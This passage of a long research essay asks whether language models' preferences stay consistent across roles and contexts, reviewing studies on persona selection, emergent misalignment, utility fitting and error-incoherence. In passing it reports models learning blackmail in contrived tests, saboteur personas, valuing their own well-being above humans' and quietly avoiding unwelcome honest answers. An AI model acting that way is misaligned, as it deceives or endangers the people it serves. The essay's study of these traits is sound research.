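A study of much simpler agents suggests the opposite. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to move through mazes to an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. For 96 of them, a second stage of training rewarded a different object. The mazes contained only one object at a time, so training never rewarded an agent for preferring one object to another.

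Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects. They used 24 objects, half of which had colors or shapes that no agent had trained on, and ran 100 trials for each of the 276 possible pairs. To see whether the choices fit one ranking, they gave each object a score and modeled the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. No set of scores could fit an agent that mostly chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

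This consistency is evidence against the measured-performance argument's conclusion that preferences outside the scored tasks will stay disordered, because nothing in the reward required it. But the agents made every choice in a maze, so the result concerns local coherence. They had no separate role in which they might have valued a red cross differently.

Brown and Young also developed a model of how a learned value spreads. An object gains value in proportion to its similarity to the trained goal, as measured by the agent's network. The networks generally gave more weight to shape than to color. If, for illustration, shape counts four times as much as color and all objects start with a value of zero, training an agent to seek a red cross until its value is 1 adds 0.8 for the cross shape and 0.2 for red. A black cross is then worth 0.8, a red ring 0.2 and a black ring nothing.

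The agent then trains on red rings until they are also worth 1. Their value rises by 0.8, of which 0.64 goes to the ring shape and 0.16 to red.

| Object | Value after training on red crosses | Value after further training on red rings |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 1.16 |
| Red ring | 0.2 | 1 |
| Black cross | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Black ring | 0 | 0.64 |

The agent was last trained on rings, but it still prefers crosses. In the real agents, too, early goals lasted through the second stage, and reversing the order of two similar goals could change the final preferences considerably. An agent can thus have a consistent ranking that neither stage of training rewarded.

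The agents had 4.8 million parameters and learned from images of mazes, so the numbers won't carry over to language models, but the dependence on similarity might. If it does, a trade-off learned in coding would spread to advice to the extent that the model represents the two situations as alike.

### One character or many habits

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) details the leading explanation of emergent misalignment, which is that training changes what kind of character the model plays. In pretraining, a language model learns to simulate the people, fictional characters and AI systems that appear in its training text. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character, because some characters would be more likely than others to give that reply to that request.

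An invented example shows why a few bad replies can matter so much. Suppose the model starts with a 90% probability that the Assistant is a careful engineer, 8% that it is a sloppy one and 2% that it is a saboteur. When a user asks for ordinary code, these characters write insecure code 1%, 50% and 90% of the time, respectively. After insecure replies, Bayes's rule gives the following probabilities.

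| Insecure replies so far | Careful engineer | Sloppy engineer | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 1 | 13% | 60% | 27% |
| 2 | Under 1% | 55% | 45% |
| 5 | Under 1% | 17% | 83% |

A saboteur is likely to give harmful medical advice too, so the bad behavior spreads. If the user had asked for insecure code and all three characters were equally willing to write it, their probabilities would have stayed at 90%, 8% and 2%. This is how Marks and colleagues explain inoculation prompting. Training may have an effect similar to applying Bayes's rule, though it doesn't literally do so.

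The same idea explains some stranger results. A model that learns to use archaic names for birds may also write that the United States has 38 states, as someone in the 19th century would have.

Persona selection predicts more consistency across domains than the measured-performance argument does. If one character produces all of a model's behavior, the model should have the same priorities when coding as when giving advice. But most of the characters come from human writing, and people make inconsistent choices in Allais's paradox and elsewhere. A model that faithfully played a human character would presumably inherit such inconsistencies. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how completely the Assistant's character explains an AI system's behavior.

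The results of Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can learn several characters and switch between them. Their training data mixed insecure code with kind, helpful conversations. A character that is malicious around code and pleasant elsewhere fits all of this data, and fits it better than one that behaves the same way everywhere. The researchers call these characters "conditional personas" and note that seemingly insignificant cues can bring out completely different ones. Each persona might have consistent preferences even though the system as a whole does not.

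*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) suggests describing models in terms of smaller pieces called cognitive patterns. These are computations inside an AI that influence its actions and that particular contexts can activate. A cleaning robot, for example, might have a pattern that makes it grab any trash in the center of its view. Training makes some patterns more influential and others less so. On this account, the two-role model could have one pattern that saves credits when it sees code and another that saves time when a manager asks for advice. These patterns would not have to be consistent with each other unless both became active at once.

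These accounts predict different results if the company were to put a manager's question inside a Python template and check what the model pays for an engineer's hour. If one character with fixed priorities is responsible, the price should stay the same. If the template brings out a different persona, the price should fall from 24 credits toward 10, and the model's honesty, caution and other traits should change too. If separate patterns are responsible, the price could fall while everything else stayed the same.

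So far the evidence doesn't clearly favor one account. The Python template made models misbehave on many unrelated questions, including in ways they hadn't been trained to, which looks more like a change of character than a single habit. But the effect of adding more bad training data varied by question. On a question that offered GPT-4o a wish, its misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then declined. A single persona that grew steadily stronger would not produce that pattern without further assumptions.

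Habits can also spread through training data that doesn't visibly contain them. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied models trained on a teacher model's answers. The new models picked up two of the teacher's traits, confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. For some sets of prompts, the trait remained when they deleted the prompts and their answers, but disappeared when they replaced the answers with a different model's. Persona selection is one of seven explanations they consider. Whatever the explanation, a developer who filters out examples of a bad trade-off may still pass it on to the new model.

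*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) gives a rough idea of how consistent a trained character can be. In 60 training runs, a small Qwen model rated its own answers from 0 to 9 and received the rating as its reward. The runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they produced quite different characters, including a Communist Party loyalist and a guardian angel of China. Most were consistent across questions. However, Zhong describes the project as a toy, and many of the models had learned to answer "yes" to everything. It is also easier for a model to talk like the same character across questions than to make the same trade-offs.

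### A shift in every role can leave the mismatch

A habit can spread to every domain without making preferences consistent. If training in coding taught the two-role model to value people's time 20% more, and the lesson transferred fully to advice, its price for an engineer's hour would rise from 10 credits to 12 in one role and from 24 to 28.8 in the other. The higher price would still be 2.4 times the lower, so the company would still lose credits. To remove the mismatch, the training would have to teach both roles the same price.

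The tests of emergent misalignment and beneficial traits count bad answers or grade answers against a list of criteria. They don't measure how much of one value a model will give up for another, so a model can become more honest on all of them and still give up honesty for different amounts of help in different situations.

Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many alignment tests and found only a weak common tendency. The average rank correlation between pairs of tests was 0.107, where 1 means identical rankings of the models and 0 means unrelated rankings. The strongest factor explained 28.2% of the variation, more than the 15.3–20.8% expected by chance. The comparable figure for Zhang and colleagues' benchmark scores, after shared training, was 86%. The two analyses used different models and methods, but they suggest that skill carries over between tests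 much better than good conduct does.

Universalizable fairness, one of the traits that Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded, comes closer to consistency because it involves applying fair standards. Scores on it rose after training, as they did for the other six traits in the direct evaluation. This is some evidence that a developer can reward consistency itself. Whether doing so would change how a model trades hours against credits is a separate question. An experiment could settle it by training a model to value an hour at 15 credits only in coding, then measuring the value it uses when giving advice.

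## How consistent the preferences of current models are

That experiment would need a way to infer from a model's choices how much it values an hour. Researchers already do this for outcomes such as lives saved and sums of money, but they disagree about how consistent the results are.

### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues started the dispute with *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote short descriptions of about 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty rates, and made 23 language models choose between two at a time. Since 500 outcomes make nearly 125,000 pairs, they concentrated on the pairs whose answers would be most informative.

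They then fitted a Thurstonian model to the choices. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a noise level σ, and it predicts that

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The fitted values are the ones that make the observed choices most likely.

Suppose the square root equals 1 for every pair. If a model chooses A over B 69% of the time, the gap between their utilities is 0.5. If it also chooses B over C 69% of the time, the gap between A and C must be 1, so the model should choose A over C 84% of the time. If it usually chooses C over A, no set of utilities will fit all three preferences.

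The utilities fitted the models' preferences well, and the fit was better for larger models. The results also held when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into seven languages, reworded them or put unrelated text in front. The models had some preferences no developer would want, such as valuing a model's own well-being above that of humans. AI Safety Newsletter's *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval* concluded that larger models' preferences have properties associated with goal-directed decision-making. The coherence argument predicts a trend like this, whatever causes it.

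### Choices that models have to act on

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models work on the tasks they chose, because a model that only states a preference doesn't have to do the task it says it prefers. In one experiment, a model picked one of two questions, mostly real ones from the website Quora, and answered it. In another, it picked one of two assignments from GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, and began work. The researchers cut off the work after 300 tokens to save money, but didn't tell the models in advance.

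Wang and colleagues measured incoherence as the share of triplets in which a model's preferences formed a cycle. On the everyday questions, cycles were rarer in models that scored higher on a general intelligence index (r = −0.67). The trend was similar on the occupational tasks.

But many models favored an option because of its position. On the occupational tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favored the first option by 257 to 1. The researchers put the options in random order, so a model that always took the first would choose randomly between the two tasks in each pair. The three pairs in a triplet have eight possible combinations of choices, two of which are cycles, so the model would show a cycle in a quarter of all triplets even with no preference among the tasks.

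When Wang and colleagues removed the models with a strong position bias, the correlation for everyday questions weakened to −0.60 across the remaining 14 models. For occupational tasks it was only −0.25 across 13 models, which could easily be chance. They consider the full results more representative because a cycle is incoherent whatever its cause. That is reasonable for someone who has to use the model. But a model can stop favoring the first option without gaining a more stable ranking of tasks, so the full trend is weaker evidence for the coherence argument than it looks.

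### Making one option better step by step

In *Incoherent Values?*, Elena Ajayi, Angelica Chowdhury and Seth Lazar object that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test, so they tested whether models' preferences extend to new cases. For each outcome they took from Mazeika and colleagues' list, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions by changing one property, such as how severe a recession is. They checked the resulting seven-step ladders and kept 100.

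Each model then compared every step of a ladder with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. If p₁ is how often it chose the worst version over a given outcome and p₇ how often it chose the best, a coherent model should satisfy

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

A series of rates such as 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90% passes this monotonicity test. If the fifth rate were 45%, the whole series would fail, even though the model chose the fifth version only one time fewer than the fourth. Each model produces 3,000 series, from 100 ladders with 30 comparisons each, and its score is the share that pass.

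| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Reasoning before answering raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models, most of all the smallest, but lowered GLM-4.5's. Larger models did not reliably score higher. GPT-5.4 scored lower than its Mini version in both columns, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 did with it. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that small models may gain coherence when developers train them on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

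When GPT-5.4 compared two steps of the same ladder directly, it chose the better one 99% of the time, with or without reasoning. The failures arose when it had to weigh each step against something else, so they don't come from misjudging which step is better.

The test is strict, because a single small dip counts as much as a complete reversal. Most series rose overall, and a curve that never fell could account for 93% of the variation in the average series. The test is also lenient in one way, because a model passes if it gives the same answer at every step. Opus 4.6, the top scorer, had notably flat curves. Turning on reasoning also reduced the share of GPT-5.4's series with a clear upward trend from 77.2% to 66.3%, so part of its gain on the test may come from flatter curves. A flat curve can be coherent, since even the best version of a minor outcome may matter less than preventing a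 war, but it is little evidence of how finely the model ranks the versions.

Ajayi and colleagues argue that these failures matter because people can trust an agent only if they are confident that its values are both reasonable and coherent. An agent might choose well every time somebody checked, but people couldn't rely on it in a slightly different situation if they couldn't predict from those choices what it would do.

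A critic could reply that trust requires only predictability, and that an incoherent agent can be predictable. If the company knows both of its model's exchange rates, it can plan for them. But it would have to measure the rate again whenever it gave the model a new role, whereas one measurement would be enough for a coherent model.

### The same choice in a different task

The ladders vary the options, while Trhlik and colleagues varied only the deployment context. They used 50 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and fitted separate utilities for each context. They set the utility of "no change" to zero so that the ratio of two utilities could serve as an exchange rate.

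The broad ranking of outcomes changed little across contexts. The average rank correlation between two contexts was 0.96, and extreme outcomes such as nuclear war stayed in the same positions. Comparisons between similarly ranked outcomes were less stable, and the most capable model's preferences changed the most.

| Model | Highest exchange rate divided by lowest, median pair | Typical ratio between two contexts | Outcomes that changed rank |
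|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.69 | 1.30 | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.15 | 1.45 | 60% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.33 | 1.52 | 70% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2.49 | 1.54 | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.68 | 1.85 | 70% |

The median pair's ratio of 2.47 is the average of the first column. It compares the two most extreme of five estimates, so sampling error alone would push it above 1. The typical ratio between two contexts, which averages 1.55, better reflects what a user would notice when switching tasks. The ratio was very large for some pairs, but an exchange rate becomes very sensitive when one outcome is worth almost nothing.

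Rewording a prompt affects models' choices much less than changing the task does. In a related experiment, models compared 15 countries on traits such as life expectancy and "better vibes." With Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task altered the choices significantly in 37% of comparisons between contexts. Paraphrasing did so in 10% of tests, and changing the randomness of the model's sampling did so in 5%. The checks in *Utility Engineering* used milder changes of this kind, so they could not have revealed the effect of changing the task. The bare question produced the second most unusual ranking of outcomes, after the Reddit post, so it is not a neutral baseline.

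A model's answers can also depend on the form of the question. Ford and colleagues asked models about a user's preferences in two ways, and the two sets of answers clearly favored opposite offers in 2% to 12.5% of 48 comparisons, depending on the model. The models were judging someone else's preferences, and people's answers also depend on how a question is framed.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested 12 models on choices between portfolios with stated returns and risks. The models' choices contained almost no cycles, and they always chose a portfolio that had both a higher return and a lower risk. But adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one of the original two changed how strongly the models preferred one original to the other. When the two portfolios were identical, most models still favored one position. Buchanan and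 Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not. Similarly, Trhlik and colleagues found that rankings were more stable across tasks than exchange rates were.

### One ranking or several

A single set of fitted utilities can also hide preferences that differ between contexts. Suppose a tester mixes equal numbers of questions from the company's two roles and repeatedly asks the model to choose between an engineer's hour and 15 credits. The model always takes the credits when coding and the hour when advising, so half its answers go each way. The fit would put the value of an hour at about 15 credits and make the model's choices look random, although they are perfectly consistent within each role.

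Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that models often behave as if they switched between several consistent rankings. Suppose a model uses the ranking A, B, C in 60% of its answers and C, A, B in the other 40%. It then always chooses A over B, but it chooses B over C and A over C only 60% of the time. A single ranking with the same amount of noise for every item could not produce this pattern, because A would be further ahead of C than of B, and the model would always choose A over C.

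In one study, seven open-weight models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities was larger and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. For nearly every combination of model and task, the model's choices departed from a single noisy ranking by more than chance would explain, even when the wording and order of the options were held fixed.

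This does not rule out every single-ranking model. A Thurstonian fit that gives each outcome its own noise level can also roughly produce the 100%, 60% and 60% pattern. But it can't produce true cycles, and Chawla and colleagues found some. For example, gpt-oss-20b would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete.

Kalai and his coauthors proved that enough rankings can explain any set of choices, so using more rankings to fit known answers better would show little. Chawla and colleagues therefore tested the rankings on answers they had held back, and several rankings often predicted those answers better than one did. On the runaway-car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. It was 2.6 for human answers, although those came from many people.

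*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found a similar pattern in moral choices. It tested five models on 12 sets of short stories, which differed in how serious the situation was and in the order of presentation. In 36 of the 60 cases, a model's choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles, but in only eight did the model follow the ranking decisively. GPT-5.2 did best, with choices that fitted a ranking in ten of the 12 sets. So even a model with a clear ranking in one set could lose it when the seriousness of the situation or the order changed.

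### Preferences that did not change the work

If fitted utilities describe something like a goal, they should affect what a model does outside a questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. Their fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which the model sometimes ranked high and sometimes low.

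Three AI judges compared the entries without seeing the prize.

| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Prize the model ranks highly, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Plea to make a strong effort, against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize, against no prize | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't improve the writing. The second result shows that the models could have done better work and that the judges would have noticed. Disbelief in the sponsor would not explain both results, because a harmful prize should then have made no difference either.

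Training might explain all four results, although Zhou and Ackerman didn't test this. Graders reward models for writing well, following instructions and refusing to help with harm, but they have no reason to score an essay higher because its prize would save pandas. If this explanation is right, the models respond to what graders have scored, as the measured-performance argument predicts.

The result undermines the inference that a model with orderly answers has goals that drive its behavior, though it does not prove that the models are incoherent. An employee may prefer one charity to another and still write equally good reports for both, and most companies would want their model to do the same. Zhou and Ackerman also cite an experiment by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which preferences predicted a model's donation advice and refusals, though their effects on task performance were mixed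 or absent. A preference may therefore affect what a model recommends without affecting how much effort it puts into a task.

### More consistent within a context, further apart between contexts

*Utility Engineering* and Wang and colleagues found that choices became more consistent as models improved. Trhlik and colleagues found the largest shifts between contexts in their most capable model. Both findings can be true, because a model can become more consistent within one context while its choices differ more between contexts.

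Suppose an early version of the company's model usually prefers 15 credits to an hour when it is coding, and the hour to the credits when it is advising. A later version always has these preferences.

| Version | Takes the hour when coding | Takes the hour when advising | Two coding answers disagree | A coding and an advising answer disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 60% | 48% | 52% |
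| Later | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A tester who asked only about coding would report a great improvement. But the later version is worse for the company in one respect, because the two roles now disagree every time, whereas the early version's errors partly hid the conflict.

More capable models may also detect more cues about their task. A weak model that gives little weight to the words "school essay" will answer as it would on Reddit. The conditional personas that Dubiński and colleagues describe would have the same effect, since a model has to detect a cue before it can respond to it. The comparison covers only five models, so the link between capability and sensitivity to context is still a guess.

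This account doesn't explain why larger models did no better on the monotonicity test, which used one kind of question throughout. The reason is probably that small errors have little effect on a utility fit but can make a model fail a monotonicity test. A model can get the large differences right, which is enough for a good fit and few cycles, and still confuse neighboring steps. The most capable models Wang and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are a generation behind the leading models of late 2026, so the trends may have changed.

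### Whether graded choices are steadier

If selection by scores explains these results, models should be most consistent where graders check their answers. Some of the evidence fits this prediction. Trhlik and colleagues treated life expectancy and democracy as objective traits because they have standard measures. Context changed a country's rank in 51.3% of cases for objective traits, compared with 89.3% for subjective ones such as beauty and coolness.

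But this difference could come from the facts themselves, without any grader. Life expectancy in Japan is the same in a school essay as in a vlog, so a model that knows the figure has a reason to give the same answer in both. The other cases in which models did well have the same problem. Every model in Buchanan and Foster's study preferred a higher return at lower risk, and nearly every model in *Incoherent Values?* recognized the better of two steps on a ladder. In both cases one option is better by any sensible standard, whether or not anyone has graded the choice.

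Models can also be inconsistent when questions have correct answers. In the study by Chawla and colleagues, the seven models needed an average of 2.3 rankings for the two factual tasks and 2.4 for jokes and moral dilemmas. OLMo 3 7B needed almost five to compare the populations of American cities, supposedly the easier factual task, but only one to compare half-lives. These are fairly small models, and a model that doesn't know the answers may guess from different clues each time.

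The consistency of a model's preferences seems to depend more on the kind of comparison than on the subject. Ajayi and colleagues used ladders to test whether a model favors an outcome more as it improves. They found the highest monotonicity for outcomes about life and species, at 89% with reasoning on, and the lowest for personal freedom, at 39%, though they had only four ladders on the first subject and three on the second. But human life was among the least stable subjects in the study by Trhlik and colleagues, which tested how a death in one part of the world compares with a death in another. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better, but the model's training text is likely to contain many conflicting attitudes about how deaths in different places compare.

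To separate the effect of grading from the effect of facts, researchers need choices that are graded but have no factually correct answer. Buchanan and Foster came close when they trained Llama 3.1 8B toward two different attitudes to risk, neither of which is correct for everyone. The model's choices then closely matched each target, so direct training can produce consistent trade-offs in one domain even when facts don't determine the right choice. If the measured-performance argument is correct, trade-offs should also stay inconsistent where nobody grades them. Testing this would require measuring the same model's attitude to risk in a domain left out of the training.

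### Why the studies cannot identify competition as the cause

All these studies measure models that developers have already released. To show that competition made models more or less coherent, a study would have to compare models that faced more competition with similar models that faced less. The strongest and weakest models in Wang and colleagues' sample differ in developer, size, age, training data and use of reasoning. Any of these differences could explain why some have fewer cycles. Wang and colleagues also had no access to base models, the versions that exist before training as assistants, so they couldn't tell which preferences came from pretraining.

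Ajayi and colleagues did test one base model. GLM-4.5's base version scored 10.1% for monotonicity, while the finished model scored 79.5% without reasoning. This gap mixes the effect of later training with the effect of measurement, because the researchers used the probabilities that the base model assigned to each answer but counted the finished model's actual answers. Probabilities nearly always differ slightly from one step to the next, so they show dips too small to change any answer.

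Some preferences seem to have arisen without commercial pressure. Wang and colleagues gave models a choice between a short and a long version of the same job. The models were more likely to choose the short one if the job was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than if it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This aversion to tedious work was stronger in more capable models. Many customers buy AI to do tedious work, so it's hard to see why they would have selected for the aversion. When left to themselves, the models wrote about abstract subjects, and nearly every model preferred questions about its own subjects to practical questions people had asked on Quora. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers' economic incentives don't seem to drive such preferences.

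Wang and colleagues also found that all 20 models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. This finding fits selection by user ratings better, since a model that has learned to please users might well avoid such questions. However, users rarely let a model choose which question to answer, so probably no one rewarded the avoidance itself. Wang and colleagues suggest that training against open flattery may have made the habit less visible without removing it.

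Developers could study selection more directly by measuring each candidate's exchange rates in several contexts before deciding which to release, then checking whether the ones they chose were more consistent than the ones they discarded. They could do the same with checkpoints from one training run under different graders. Outsiders can't make this comparison because they usually see only the released model.

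### When a different context should change the answer

A model that gives different answers in a school essay and a vlog may have changed only its guess about what the user wants. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate such guesses from changes in the model's own preferences. The distinction is especially important in their vlog task, where the model has to speak as the user. A ghostwriter can call one country cooler in a travel video and another cooler in a homework assignment without being inconsistent, because neither opinion has to be the writer's own and the aim in both is to suit the client.

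Some shifts are harder to defend this way. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script, and for none in the other three contexts. A teacher and a video audience may want different styles of argument, but that is no reason for the model to change how much weight it gives a human life.

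A change of context can justify a different trade-off if it changes the outcomes or whose priorities the model should follow. Testers could hold both fixed by telling the company's model, in both roles, that the company values an engineer's hour at 15 credits, that its engineers are equally busy, and that it will act on the model's choice. If the model then used a rate of 15 in both roles, the original gap probably came from different assumptions about the company's priorities. If the rates stayed at 10 and 24, the model would be responding to the task itself, and the company would have good reason to call that a fault.

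## Whether greater capability brings more consistent behavior

If models became more consistent as they became more capable, a developer could fix inconsistency by waiting for better models. Competition for high scores would then make models more consistent even if no test measured consistency. Studies of preferences give mixed evidence for this trend. Researchers have also looked for it in models' mistakes and probability estimates, which are easier to judge because the questions have right answers.

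### A survey about intelligence and coherence

In 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that smarter entities tend to behave less coherently, an idea he called the hot mess theory of intelligence. He tested it with a small survey of scientists he knew. Four volunteers listed 60 entities: machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the participants his hypothesis. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026), which he co-wrote, describes the survey alongside new experiments.

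Five raters ranked entities by how smart they were, and six ranked them by how coherent they were. Among living things, AI models and organizations alike, the entities ranked as smarter tended to be ranked as less coherent.

The rankings record eleven people's opinions rather than measured behavior. The participants mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. One reason may be that the coherence question asked at once how well a single fixed utility function would explain the entity's behavior, whether its goals were consistent, and whether it undermined itself. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that smarter entities may also seem less coherent only because people find their plans harder to follow.

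A commenter on the critical post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* thinks the survey participants probably had a point, because organizations and people can gain abilities faster than they integrate them. Google is more capable than it was with fewer than ten employees, but its parts are less well coordinated. Someone who learns a textbook superficially can solve its problems without connecting the theorems to anything else they know. Coherence here means making good trade-offs between one's parts, which is close to global coherence. The argument is plausible, but a survey of opinions can't show whether it holds for AI systems.

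### How much of a model's error is random

Hägele and colleagues replaced opinions with measurements. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much the answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

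Suppose two models must choose the capital of Australia from Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. Model X says Sydney 90% of the time and Canberra 10%. Model Y says Canberra 90% of the time, Sydney 5% and Melbourne 5%. One version of the measure writes each answer as a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen city and 0 for the others. The error is the squared distance from the correct list, (1, 0, 0, 0), so a wrong answer has an error of 2 and a right one has an error of 0. Model X's average answer is (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0), and its squared distance from the correct list is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62.

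| Model | Wrong answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (usually says Sydney) | 90% | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |
| Y (occasionally picks a wrong city) | 10% | 0.20 | 0.015 | 0.185 | 92.5% |

Model Y makes one ninth as many mistakes, but its error-incoherence is about nine times as high. With only two options, a model that is right with probability p has an error of 2(1 − p) and a variance of 2p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. As it improves from 60% right to 90%, its error-incoherence rises from 60% to 90%, although its answers vary less. A rising score on this measure therefore doesn't mean that a model is becoming more erratic.

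### Longer reasoning, harder questions and larger models

The models in the main experiments were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, responded to safety questions on subjects such as being disconnected, and tried to fix software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. For each attempted fix, Hägele and colleagues recorded which of the software's tests passed.

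Error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more random. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, however, raised accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Length itself may therefore not be the cause. An unusually long answer could instead be a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

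The effect of model size on the consistency of errors depended on how hard the questions were. Hägele and colleagues grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models did better in every group. Their remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions, while error-incoherence stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy.

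They also trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to that point, but their bias (consistent error) fell faster than their variance (inconsistent error).

Averaging several attempts is one remedy. The average of ten independent answers has the same bias as a single answer but a tenth of the variance, so Model Y's error-incoherence would fall from 92.5% to about 55%. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this effect with o4-mini. But an agent can't average actions it has already taken, such as deleting a file.

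"The Hot Mess of AI" concludes that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. For selection, it matters more that random errors lower a model's average score just as systematic ones do. Developers who select for higher scores are therefore already selecting against random errors, and buyers who pay for repeated success strengthen that selection. A model can become more dependable on long tasks even as a growing share of its remaining errors is random.

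### What the measure leaves out

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper's measure would count a rock, or a broken model that always gives the same answer, as extremely coherent. The measure would also count a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 as almost completely incoherent, though errors that small give no reason to think the model would be bad at pursuing a goal.

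The post also disputes how the paper presented its results on size. In most experiments, error-incoherence fell or stayed the same as models grew. For Google's Gemma 3 models, it fell on four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions. The small networks failed to reach the lowest point because they lacked skill, so their bias is weak evidence about models that can reach a goal but pursue the wrong one.

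A reply from the paper's side accepted some of this criticism. It conceded that the term "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and promised revisions. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the conference website still uses "incoherence," while the later version defines "error-incoherence." In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent, and describe the result on longer tasks as their most robust finding. These changes bring the claims much closer to the evidence.

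Variance also combines failures with different causes. An agent might forget an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, act without looking up a fact it needed, or weigh the same two considerations differently from run to run. Repeating the instruction just before the decision would help only with forgetting. Only the inconsistent weighing concerns the agent's preferences.

Error-incoherence can entirely fail to detect a mismatch in preferences between roles, as the company's two-role model shows. Suppose the company values an engineer's hour at 15 credits and offers the model either an hour or 12 credits, so the right choice is the hour. The model values an hour at 10 credits when coding, so it always takes the credits, but at 24 when advising, so it always takes the hour. Its error-incoherence is 0 because its answers never vary within a role.

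If the tester treated the role as a random detail of the prompt, the model would be right half the time and its error-incoherence would be 50%. The result depends on which differences between prompts count as noise. Hägele and colleagues varied the sample questions placed before each multiple-choice question, but they didn't move a question from one job to another.

### Forecasts that contradict one another

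Testers can check whether related forecasts are consistent before anyone knows what will happen. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, created ten such checks. One requires the probabilities that an event will and won't happen to add up to 100%.

They score a violation by the profit a trader could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. Each forecast becomes the opening price in a market that rewards traders for improving it. A trader who moves a probability from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't.

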